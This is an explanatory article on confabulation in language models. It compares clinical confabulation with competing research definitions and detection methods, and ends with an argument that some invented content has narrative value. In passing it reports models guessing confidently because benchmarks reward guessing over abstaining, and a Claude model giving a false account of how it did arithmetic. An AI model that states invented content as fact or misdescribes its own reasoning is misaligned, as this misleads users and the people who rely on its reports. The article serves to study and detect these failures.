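# Confabulation in language models: whether some invented content is useful

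## How language models produce falsehoods, and what confabulation means in psychiatry

Large language models are computer programs that write text. They underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to answer questions, summarise documents, write stories and draft code. The models also write things that have no basis, such as the title of a book that was never published or the wrong birthday for a person. A neutral term for this is unsupported content, meaning anything a model writes that neither its given sources nor known facts support. When a model presents such content as fact, AI researchers usually call it hallucination, and most of them want to eliminate it. A smaller group argues that some unsupported content is useful for telling stories, thinking about gaps in the historical record, or proposing ideas that scientists can test. This group often prefers the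 psychiatric term confabulation.

### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the program processes an enormous body of text and learns to assign a probability to each word that could come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To write, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris", because the training text contains that continuation many times. After "Her birthday is", the training text gives strong grounds for expecting a date but perhaps none for expecting one date over another, and the program still picks something that looks like a date.

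According to OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), models are trained only on examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling and closing brackets follow consistent patterns, so those errors disappear as models grow, but birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out an animal's birthday from a photograph.

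In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Nothing in the form of the three answers shows that they are wrong.

Bad training text makes this worse, but pretraining pushes a model towards errors even when every sentence in the text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved this for facts that appear only once in the text, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the text repeats them so often. Kalai and colleagues think it would be a mistake to blame all these errors on producing text one word at a time, since people do that too and the proof applies to any program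 that developers fit to the statistics of language.

A model can also get a fact wrong when the correct fact was in its training text. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced individual false statements back to the training text and sorted them into three groups: those where the text had the correct fact, those where it had a wrong fact or one that misleads out of context, and those where it had neither.

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to make it abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying "I don't know". Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied how one of its models abstains. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a circuit that produces a refusal is on by default. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entities" signal switches the refusal off. For an unknown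 name, Michael Batkin, the refusal stays on. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, the model asserted quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error also occurs without intervention, typically when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The model then "proceeds to confabulate", by which Anthropic means that it generates a plausible but untrue answer.

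The way models are graded gives developers a reason to tolerate this. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing raises a model's expected score. OpenAI published figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it would rank below o4-mini on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

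### Factuality and faithfulness

A model's output is factual if it agrees with the real world, and faithful if it agrees with the source or instructions the user supplied. An output can be one without the other. Suppose a user gives a model a passage claiming that "water has a smell" and asks what the passage says about water. If the model replies that water has a smell, the reply is faithful to the passage but false. If it replies that water is odourless, the reply is factual but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, uses this second case to show how a true statement can count as a hallucination.

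A model can also give a true answer that doesn't follow the user's instruction. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and is told that the capital is Paris.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) is an influential early study from Google of the difference between unsupported and false content. It examined programs that compress a BBC news article into one sentence. One article described the politician Zac Goldsmith's run for mayor of London but never mentioned the year of the election. A program's summary added "2016", which was correct, and called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", though no such politician exists. The article supported neither detail, but only the name was false.

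Lucky additions like "2016" were rare. Human annotators checked summaries of 500 articles and found unsupported content in more than 70% of them. Most of it was new rather than garbled from the article, and over 90% of the new material was wrong. Those programs are very old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but researchers still use the two categories. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, divides hallucination the same way.

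The journalists' own one-sentence summaries often contained true information that was missing from the article, and Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions from a program if they were true and improved the summary. They also remarked that open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, "requires the model to hallucinate text", so they described the same behaviour as an error in one task and a requirement in another. Licensed invention is a convenient name for unsupported content that the task permits, such as an invented character in a story that the user requested.

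### The clinical terms

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Huang and colleagues say this only loosely resembles what language models do. A model that outputs a wrong birthday, for example, has not misperceived anything.

Confabulation is a disorder of memory rather than perception, in which a person gives a false account of something without intending to deceive. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, who has memory impairments after damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry correctly reports that he is married with four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, but he has been married for thirty years. When asked how he came to have four children in four months, he says that he and his wife adopted them, which is also false. He believes both answers, and the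 second is a sensible inference from the first.

Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulation, which comes in reply to a question or a memory test, as Henry's did, from spontaneous confabulation, which comes without a prompt and which patients may act on. *Spontaneous Confabulation and the Adaptation of Thought to Ongoing Reality* (Schnider, 2003) describes a 58-year-old woman in hospital who believed that she was at home and had to feed her baby, who was by then over thirty. Another patient, a dentist, kept leaving the hospital because he thought patients were waiting at his clinic. A third, in Berne, thought he was in Bordeaux. He admitted that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux but added: "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

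These accounts usually draw on real material. The woman had once had a baby to feed, and the dentist had patients. They can also sound entirely plausible to a stranger. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG had problems too and sent him along. The radiologist suspected nothing, although there was no friend.

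Schnider doubts the popular explanation that patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory, at least as a general account. When researchers asked patients about things that do not exist ("Who is Princess Lolita?"), the confabulators were no more inclined to answer than other patients with amnesia. The explanation fits language models better. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, all three gave confident but wrong expansions. The comparison is rough because the tests were different, but it is a reason not to assume that language models confabulate by the same mechanism as patients.

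Schnider's team measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words that patients added when recalling a list. Patients who added more false words also tended to recall somewhat more of the true words and to do better on a test of verbal fluency. Schnider interprets the false words as a side effect of retrieving more. The team found no such link for spontaneous confabulation. These results come from brain-damaged people recalling word lists, and showing anything similar in a language model would take separate experiments.

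Healthy people also produce provoked confabulations. When pressed about a holiday they half remember, they may supply details that never happened. The consequences can be grave in police interviews. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* describes suspects who replace gaps in memory with imagined experiences and come to believe them. In the best-known demonstration of confabulation in healthy people, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. As Bortolotti retells it, the shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but when the experimenters asked why, they cited things like softness or colour and never mentioned position.

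Philosophers disagree about whether a confabulation has to be false. Bortolotti prefers to define it by its lack of grounding, because someone without access to the evidence can still hit on the truth by accident. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, rejects both definitions. He defines a confabulated memory as one that lacks the right causal connection to an earlier record of the event, whether or not it is correct. On either view, "2016" in the summary about Goldsmith seems to be a hard case, because it was true and did not come from the article, though it may well have come from the program's training text.

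### One sentence in three settings

Consider, as a hypothetical case, Ann Tolley, who kept a draper's shop in Norwich in the 1840s. The archives hold records of her baptism and marriage and eleven years of her tidy account books, but nothing about her childhood. A language model writes, without any supporting document, that she was keeping her father's accounts at nine because he could not read.

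The same sentence could appear in three different responses. One user asks for a short biography of Tolley, and the sentence appears between her baptism and her marriage, in the same tone as both. Another user asks for a short story about her, and the sentence opens it. A historian who wonders how a girl of her background learned bookkeeping asks for ten possibilities that fit the surviving records, and the sentence is fourth on the list, after a charity school and before an uncle in trade.

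In each case the words are the same, the model produced them by picking one probable word after another, and there is no evidence for them. The difference could lie in the request, in what a reader will take the sentence to be, or in whether anybody means to check it. "I don't know" would have been a good answer for the biographer but useless to the person who wanted a story. If a letter later showed that Tolley's father could not read and that she kept the books, the biography would prove accurate, but it is much less clear that the model would have done a better job of writing it.

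"Confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story. According to Bortolotti, a person's confabulated story has the same relation to the evidence as a piece of fiction, but the teller sincerely offers it as true. The difference between confabulation and fiction then depends on the teller's state of mind. It is not obvious that a language model has any such state, so the difference may have to lie in the request or the reader instead.

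Much of the disagreement about cases like Tolley's is about what counts as confabulation in a language model. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for confident errors that no rewording of the question will correct. That test makes no sense for a short story, and other researchers define the word differently. People also disagree about whether confabulation has any value. Kalai and colleagues treat it as an error that varies in how much harm it does, so that a made-up acronym is less harmful than a made-up weight limit for a lift, while its defenders think some of it does good. Whether the word should imply a fault is also disputed. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to a medical journal, prefers "confabulation" to "hallucination" because the older term wrongly places the fault in perception, but still takes confabulation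 to be a fault.

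## What AI researchers mean by confabulation

Several groups have given confabulation technical meanings that conflict. Suppose somebody asks a language model for the capital of Australia in ten different wordings, and the model answers "Sydney" every time, though the capital is Canberra. Kim and colleagues would call this a confabulation, as would the US government's standards body. The definition in a 2024 *Nature* paper would exclude it, and a more recent taxonomy puts errors like this in another category.

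Whether confabulation is a distinct kind of hallucination depends on the definition. Some definitions pick out errors that behave differently from the rest, but they don't pick out the same errors.

### Answers that change from run to run

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" only for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". They call an answer arbitrary if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed, a number that determines which of the probable words the model picks. In their example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C, a mutant protein, and sometimes answers KRAS G12D, although the instructions are identical.

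Farquhar and colleagues don't count errors with other causes as confabulation. A model may repeat a misconception that was common in its training text, which is probably what happens with "Sydney". It may also produce a falsehood because its training rewarded doing so, or reason badly in a systematic way. They think it unhelpful to lump all of these together as hallucination, because quite different mechanisms can produce similar symptoms.

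Farquhar and colleagues think models confabulate because they lack knowledge, which should make their answers vary from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday did. They measure this variation with semantic entropy, which takes three steps to compute.

1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in the main experiments), with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
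2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" imply each other as answers to a question about the capital of France. Farquhar and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5, make these judgements.
3. Give each group a probability p and compute the entropy, H = −Σ p log p. The probability comes from adding up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group. If the developer doesn't reveal those, the group's share of the ten answers works about as well.

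Say that five of the ten answers name one protein, three name a second and two name a third. The groups have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms,

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03 nats,

where a nat is simply the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean the same thing, there is a single group with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. If all ten are different, it is ln 10, or about 2.30, the most that ten answers can give.

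The grouping is what makes the method new. Entropy over exact wordings would be high for a model that gave one correct answer in ten different phrasings. When Farquhar and colleagues asked the model LLaMA 2 Chat 70B which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants, it kept changing the sentence but always meant industrial construction, so the semantic entropy was low. When they asked what the protein STARD10 does, its answers really did differ. One had the protein regulating cell movement, another had it regulating the exchange of genetic material during cell division, and a third had it breaking down fats in the liver. (It transports fats.)

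Grouping can also fail when correct answers differ in detail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the same model sometimes said 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Both answers were right, but the program put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, ranging from trivia to school arithmetic. They scored it by the probability that it would rate a random correct answer as more trustworthy than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for a method that has the model judge whether its own answer is true.

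This is a clear improvement, but the researchers tested whether semantic entropy predicted wrong answers of any kind, including the consistent errors that their definition of confabulation excludes. Semantic entropy did better than methods that could in principle catch consistent errors too, and the researchers infer from this that confabulations are a large share of all errors. That inference is reasonable but indirect. They also withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes with them, so the experiment itself caused some of the models' ignorance. The models date from 2023, and confabulations could be quite a different share of errors today.

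Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that writes the same biography twice may discuss the person's family one time and their career the next, and that difference in topic doesn't show whether the facts are unreliable. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online, and extracted 150 factual claims from the results. For each claim, a model wrote questions to which the claim could be the answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

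The same procedure would be useful to the biographer of Ann Tolley, the hypothetical Norwich draper. If the model gives a different account each time of how she learned bookkeeping, the entropy will be high, and the biographer should trust none of them. But the historian who asked for ten possibilities wanted this variety, so for that historian high entropy is a sign that the model did as asked. We also can't strictly call the sentence about her father a confabulation in Farquhar's sense, because that requires the sentence to be wrong, and no record shows whether it is.

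If a model answers "Sydney" ten times, the semantic entropy is zero. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), adding that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones. Other researchers have still adopted the narrow meaning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for instance, uses "confabulation" for answers that are arbitrary or that contradict one another when the model repeats the task.

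### Answers that no rewording corrects

Kim and colleagues came to the term "confabulation" because they were dissatisfied with how their field uses "hallucination". They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as a departure from the source and 4% as a self-contradiction within a response. They also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers. Twenty-three agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

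They propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations and dividing these into semantic illusions and confabulations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah. A model has a semantic illusion if it gets a question wrong but gets it right after some change to the wording, instructions or randomness setting that adds no information. If no such change produces the right answer, and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation.

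To apply the test, Kim and colleagues asked two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, questions from SimpleQA and a trivia set, TriviaQA. Each question had 30 paraphrases, which they combined with five randomness settings and three different instructions to give only the answer. The labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases. With that many, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions, and in 2% the model expressed uncertainty.

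They then added a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, so the number of confabulations depends heavily on whether the researcher tells the model it can say it doesn't know. The drop doesn't show that the models had become reliably candid, because a question is not counted as a confabulation if the model admits ignorance even once.

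The best evidence that the division is useful comes from attempts to correct the errors. Kim and colleagues re-ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. When the model was not invited to say "I don't know", methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they caught but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

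Kim and colleagues mostly answer the objection that this is circular because confabulations are defined as the errors that persist when the question is reworded. They reply that the correction methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears in methods that don't use rewording.

Lucky guesses are harder to rule out. When a question counted as a semantic illusion, the typical model answered only 13% to 17% of the variants correctly. The model may have stored the fact and usually failed to retrieve it, or it may have been guessing and sometimes been right. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases contained no hints, but a model can guess correctly without them. With enough attempts, a model that has no information about Adam Kalai's birthday will name the right day, and the question will move from confabulation to semantic illusion. The researchers do warn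 that the labels depend on the variants used, and they treat the labels as diagnostic tools rather than fixed properties of a model.

This definition is nearly the reverse of the one Farquhar and colleagues use. A model that answers "Sydney" every time is confabulating by Kim and colleagues' definition but not by Farquhar and colleagues'. Farquhar and colleagues introduce confabulation with the sotorasib example, but Kim and colleagues would call the wrong answers there semantic illusions, because the model sometimes gives the right target. Both groups would say a model is confabulating if it gives a different wrong birthday each time, never gives the right one and never admits to guessing.

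Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, but the later one does not cite the earlier, and neither definition was a correction of the other. Both groups attribute confabulation to the model lacking the knowledge to answer. Farquhar and colleagues expect such a model to give inconsistent answers, while Kim and colleagues expect it never to answer correctly, whether or not its wrong answers vary. Neither sign is certain. A model that has learned from its training text that Sydney is Australia's capital is not ignorant in the same way as a model guessing at a birthday, but Kim's test cannot distinguish the two. Farquhar's test can, but it would not flag the Sydney error.

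### Any confident falsehood

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists confabulation as one of twelve risks in AI 600-1, its 2024 guidance on generative AI. The guidance, part of NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, defines confabulation as the "production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users.

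NIST's longer entry also applies the word to outputs that diverge from the prompt or contradict something the model wrote earlier. The term therefore covers failures of faithfulness as well as factuality. NIST mentions "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for the same thing, so it treats confabulation as a more formal word for hallucination rather than a type of it.

NIST's broad definition makes sense for managing risk. In one of NIST's examples, a false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The patient is in the same danger whether the model would repeat the mistake or make a different one next time. But an engineer choosing a detector would need to know which the model would do, and the definition doesn't distinguish between the two.

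According to a footnote, non-factual content can be desirable in audio, images and video, and confabulated falsehoods are mostly a problem in text. The footnote omits written fiction, though the same reasoning seems to apply there.

NIST has not replaced this wording. In mid-2026, its website described the parent document, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, as under revision but listed only the July 2024 version of the generative AI volume.

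### Answers in the wrong region

A company that uses somebody else's model usually can't inspect its internals, and asking every question ten times is expensive. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) therefore examines which errors such a company could catch from one question and one answer.

The method uses sentence encoders, programs that turn text into a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Texts with similar vocabulary and subject matter have nearby points, so acceptable answers to a question should occupy a region of the sphere, which Marín calls the plausibility region. The taxonomy sorts errors by their location on the sphere.

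- Unfaithfulness, in the variant that Marín studies, is an answer that stays closer to the question than to the document the user supplied.
- Confabulation is an answer outside the plausibility region, such as one that invents an institution or a mechanism.
- A factual error within the frame is a false answer inside the region, sharing its vocabulary and form with the correct one.

Marín's example of an error within the frame is naming "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. An encoder places it about where it places "Canberra", because nothing in the encoder's training distinguishes true sentences from false ones. The three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai would presumably fall in the same category, since they look just like a right one. The birthdays are a clear case of confabulation under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, but Marín's seems to rule them out.

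To test this, Marín needed false answers that had not been made false on purpose. Many test sets contain falsehoods that a language model was instructed to write, and a detector may learn to recognise signs of that instruction. Marín instead adapted the clinical idea of provoked confabulation. A non-expert answered questions from memory, and wrote an answer even when they didn't know. Marín paired each result with a verified answer of similar length, so that a detector could not use length to identify the false one. This yielded 212 pairs in nine domains, including medicine, finance, law and programming.

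All 212 false answers came from one English speaker, a serious limit that Marín acknowledges. The answers also may not all be confabulation in the clinical sense. Henry believed what he said about his children, but the procedure doesn't require the writer to believe an answer, and some answers may be closer to a student's bluff in an exam.

Marín then measured how often an encoder placed the correct answer closer to the question than the false one. Guessing would score 50%. Depending on the encoder, the rate was 88% to 97% for HaluEval, a widely used set of falsehoods written by ChatGPT, but only 69% to 78% for those written by people. When Marín had a recent Claude model write plausible false answers to the same 212 questions, the rates were about as low as for the human answers. High scores on HaluEval are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will do on other falsehoods.

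The rate also varied by subject. It was 57% in domains where answers follow a fixed template, such as programming, and 88% in domains where answers explain how something works. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the writer said it corrects protein folding, when it actually cuts DNA. This brought in vocabulary from a neighbouring subject and moved the answer away from the correct one. The writer also said that GROUP BY, a command for sorting database rows into groups, splits a query among several computers. This is just as wrong, but it reads like a normal explanation of a database command, and the encoders had trouble telling it from the truth.

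The GROUP BY answer also shows a problem with the definition. It keeps the vocabulary and form of a correct answer, so by Marín's criteria it looks like a factual error within the frame, but it is labeled a confabulation in the data because of how the writer produced it. Marín uses "confabulation" both for a way of producing an answer and for where an answer falls, and the two don't always match.

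The geometric categories work better for predicting what detectors will miss. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, each with a true answer and a popular misconception. A measure that Marín designed to detect confabulations scored 0.535 on it, where 0.5 is chance. Two simpler methods scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate the misconceptions above the true answers. Marín has not proved that such errors are undetectable for every encoder, but it would be unwise to rely on this kind of detector for an answer like "Sydney".

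### False accounts of a model's own reasoning

People also use the word when a model gets the answer right but misdescribes how it got there. NIST warns of "confabulated logic or citations" that appear to justify an answer and lead users to trust it. Anthropic's work on tracing Claude's internal computations, which found the refusal circuit, includes an example in which the model added 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it. The case resembles the shoppers who praised the softness of stockings they had chosen by position. None of the tests above would flag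 it, because the sum is correct, and a model that gives the school explanation every time has a semantic entropy of zero. The researchers could tell that the explanation was false only because they had looked inside the model.

### The definitions side by side

The researchers in the table all treat confabulation as a fault, but Peiqi Sui and colleagues define it by its similarity to human storytelling and think it can be valuable.

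| Whose sense | What counts | What is excluded | Is any value implied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Wrong answers that change for irrelevant reasons, such as the random seed | Consistent errors, falsehoods that training rewarded, systematic failures of reasoning | No. It is an error to detect |
| Kim and colleagues | Confident errors that persist under every rewording, instruction and randomness setting tried | Errors that some variant corrects (semantic illusions); questions on which the model admits uncertainty | No. It is the hardest kind of error to correct |
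| NIST | Confident false content, including departures from the prompt and self-contradictions | Little in text | No. It is a risk, though non-factual images, audio and video can be desirable |
| Marín | Answers outside the region where acceptable answers lie | False answers that resemble the correct one; answers that stay close to the question and ignore the supplied document | No. It is an error that a detector can sometimes catch |
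| The sense applied to self-explanation | A false account of how the model reached its answer | Errors in the answer itself | No. It can win trust that the model has not earned |

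## The case that confabulation is a storytelling resource

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) defend the behaviour that the researchers in the table want to detect and remove. They accept that false answers do harm in fields like law and medicine, but they think confabulation has value because it resembles the way people use stories to make sense of things. They also think developers who try to eliminate it could remove an ability that matters for communication.

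They define confabulation as "a latent narrative impulse to generate more substantive and coherent outputs". On this view, a model tends to arrange the information it has into a consistent story, and when it lacks the details to do so, it makes up plausible ones. The sentence about Ann Tolley keeping her father's accounts is a good example because it gives a reason for her skill at bookkeeping. If that sentence is false, the falsehood is a by-product of making the story consistent.

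Sui and colleagues argue that hallucinated replies read more like stories than truthful ones do, and that text that reads more like a story is also more coherent. They conclude that people are likely to benefit from hallucinated replies, because people benefit from both stories and coherence. They ran experiments on the first two claims and rely on research about people for the rest.

### Why stories help people

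Much of that research comes from the communication scholar Walter Fisher, who proposed the "narrative paradigm" in 1984, the idea that people communicate mainly by telling stories and only secondarily by formal argument. Fisher thought listeners judge a story by its coherence (whether it is consistent with itself) and its fidelity (whether it fits what they know of the world and of other stories). Sui and colleagues also cite studies in which stories persuaded people better than structured arguments did, particularly about health.

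The Tolley sentence would pass both of Fisher's tests whether or not it was true, since nobody would be surprised to learn that a shopkeeper had kept books as a girl. Fidelity is a match with what the listener believes, and a plausible invention about an obscure draper contradicts none of those beliefs. Persuasiveness is also a strange thing to count in favour of false stories, since if a chatbot gives somebody the wrong dose of a medicine, it would be better for the answer to be unconvincing.

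Cognitive narratology, the study of how stories and minds work together, offers a different kind of support. Scholars in this field think that people use stories to organise their experience. Imagining events that did not happen lets people test and revise their picture of the world, and some scholars trace this to an evolved taste for play. The early AI researchers Roger Schank and Robert Abelson were interested in the same ability, and proposed that a program could store typical sequences of events and use them to understand very short accounts. Anyone who hears that a man ordered soup and left a tip will assume that he ate the soup, filling the gap with plausible content that is usually right.

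Sui and colleagues' last example is narrative medicine, in which doctors pay close attention to the stories patients tell about their illnesses. A serious illness can wreck a person's understanding of their own life. Telling the story gives them back some control over it, and helps the doctor who listens know them as more than a list of symptoms. Sui and colleagues write that narrative medicine has improved patients' outcomes, citing two works. One is a randomised trial in diabetes. The other, by Heather Coats and colleagues, is described in its title as a study protocol, which sets out the plan for a study rather than its results.

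A bigger difficulty with the medical example is that these patients are describing illnesses they really have. If telling the story helps them, that is evidence for the value of stories and has little to do with invention. The same goes for most of what Fisher and the narratologists describe. To defend confabulation in particular, Sui and colleagues would need evidence that people can benefit from an account that has no basis.

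### What people gain by confabulating

Bortolotti argues that they can. Sui and colleagues don't cite this work, but it is probably the best philosophical support for their position.

Bortolotti describes Laura, who has dementia and says she was working in the office that morning, though she retired long ago and spent the morning in hospital. Her false claim still preserves an important fact about her, that she used to have a job, and it lets her think of herself as capable. Henry's claim that his children were adopted likewise helps him keep a consistent account of his life. Both also keep talking to other people, when they might otherwise withdraw for fear of getting things wrong.

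Healthy people get similar benefits, according to Bortolotti. For example, a company director might hire Tim over the equally qualified Arya because of a bias she is unaware of. When asked why, she says that Tim was more confident and had more experience. This explanation is unfounded, and it leads her to further false beliefs about both candidates. But it helps her see herself as someone who decides for reasons, and Bortolotti cites psychological research suggesting that people who see themselves this way persist longer and solve problems better. The explanation also gives her colleagues something to dispute, for instance by comparing the two CVs.

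Bortolotti calls some irrational beliefs "epistemically innocent". The blog post *Delusions revisited* explains that such beliefs, though still irrational, help people gain knowledge in ways that would otherwise be difficult or impossible. The lack of alternatives matters because Bortolotti doesn't think a confabulated explanation represents reality better than an accurate one. The director usually has no accurate explanation to give, since she can't observe her own bias.

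Confabulation also has drawbacks for the person who confabulates. In *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, Bortolotti and Sullivan‐Bissett (2018) acknowledge that false memories make patients less trustworthy as communicators, though also more confident. Bortolotti discusses a harder case, raised by Elly Vintiadis, in another blog post, *Confabulation: good, bad, or inevitable?* A victim of domestic violence excuses her partner by saying that he had too much to drink. On Bortolotti's account, the story preserves her sense of agency, and because she shares it with others, somebody may eventually convince her that she is being abused. Vintiadis replies that in a society where men commonly beat women, nobody will challenge the story. It would then count as innocent without doing her any good.

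Vintiadis's objection applies to chatbots too. A confabulation is only a useful start to a conversation if the other person can challenge it. The director's colleagues have the CVs, but most readers of a short biography of Tolley can't tell which sentence the model invented.

Puddifoot and Bortolotti (2018), in *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, make a more modest claim. They argue that the mental processes behind some memory errors also make people more likely to gain true beliefs and knowledge, and that this benefit justifies tolerating the errors. This version would help Sui and colleagues most. They offer their experiments as evidence that a single tendency in language models may produce both good stories and false answers. If it does, developers might have reason to tolerate some false answers, even though those answers have no value in themselves.

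### Measuring how far a reply reads as a story

The experiments use three collections of replies from conversations.

FaithDial is based on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one person asks about a topic and another, the "wizard", replies with the help of a sentence from Wikipedia. To build FaithDial, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) paid workers to label the wizards' replies and rewrite the faulty ones. Sui and colleagues used the original versions of 21,445 rewritten replies.

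The second collection has 2,397 replies, some written by people and some by three older language models. Sui and colleagues call it BEGIN, but it appears to come from *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), which used a set of labels called BEGIN. The third collection is the dialogue part of HaluEval, with 10,000 truthful replies and 10,000 false ones.

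To score the replies, Sui and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise stories. They started from ELECTRA, a language model suited to sorting text rather than writing it, and trained it on 502 Reddit posts and comments from *Where Do People Tell Stories Online?* (2023), which the researchers had read and marked as containing a story or not. Antoniak, Mire and colleagues defined a story in that paper as a sequence of connected events involving at least one person, and two events can be enough. A student who says they began a degree in computer science and then switched because another subject was more interesting has told a story. Somebody who mentions ordering an Xbox and also buying an adapter has not, because the events are listed without being connected.

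Sui and colleagues treat the trained classifier's probability that a text contains a story as the text's narrativity. On Antoniak's test data, the classifiers they trained scored a random story higher than a random non-story 83% to 85% of the time.

| Collection | Mean narrativity, hallucinated | Mean narrativity, truthful | Gap in standard deviations | How often a hallucinated reply would outscore a truthful one |
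|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 | 65% |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 | 53% |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 | 64% |

The first two columns of numbers are Sui and colleagues' results, and the last two are calculated from them. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is about 0.18 in FaithDial, so a gap of 0.102 is a little over half a standard deviation. The last column gives the chance that a random hallucinated reply scores higher than a random truthful one if the scores follow a bell curve, where 50% would mean no difference.

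The gaps in FaithDial and BEGIN are moderate. The gap in HaluEval is tiny and comes from the low end of the scale, where there are more truthful replies than false ones with little story in them. At the high end, truthful replies score slightly higher, with a quarter of them above 0.768, compared with a quarter of the false ones above 0.759.

Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds that a reply is hallucinated change with its narrativity. They counted partly hallucinated replies as hallucinated. For narrativity x, the result was

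ln(odds) = 0.368 + 0.631x.

If one reply scores 0.18 higher than another, its odds of being hallucinated are about 12% greater (e^(0.631 × 0.18) ≈ 1.12). For example, a reply that scores 0.68 has a 69% probability of being hallucinated, compared with 66% for one that scores 0.50. The result is highly statistically significant, but with 43,842 replies even a very weak association would be.

Sui and colleagues write that this regression covers FaithDial and BEGIN, but those two collections have 23,842 replies together, not the reported 43,842. Adding HaluEval's 20,000 gives the reported total exactly. The regression equation also suggests that HaluEval was included. At the average narrativity of all three collections, it predicts that 68% of replies are hallucinated, which is the true share when the three are pooled. The share in FaithDial and BEGIN alone is 83%.

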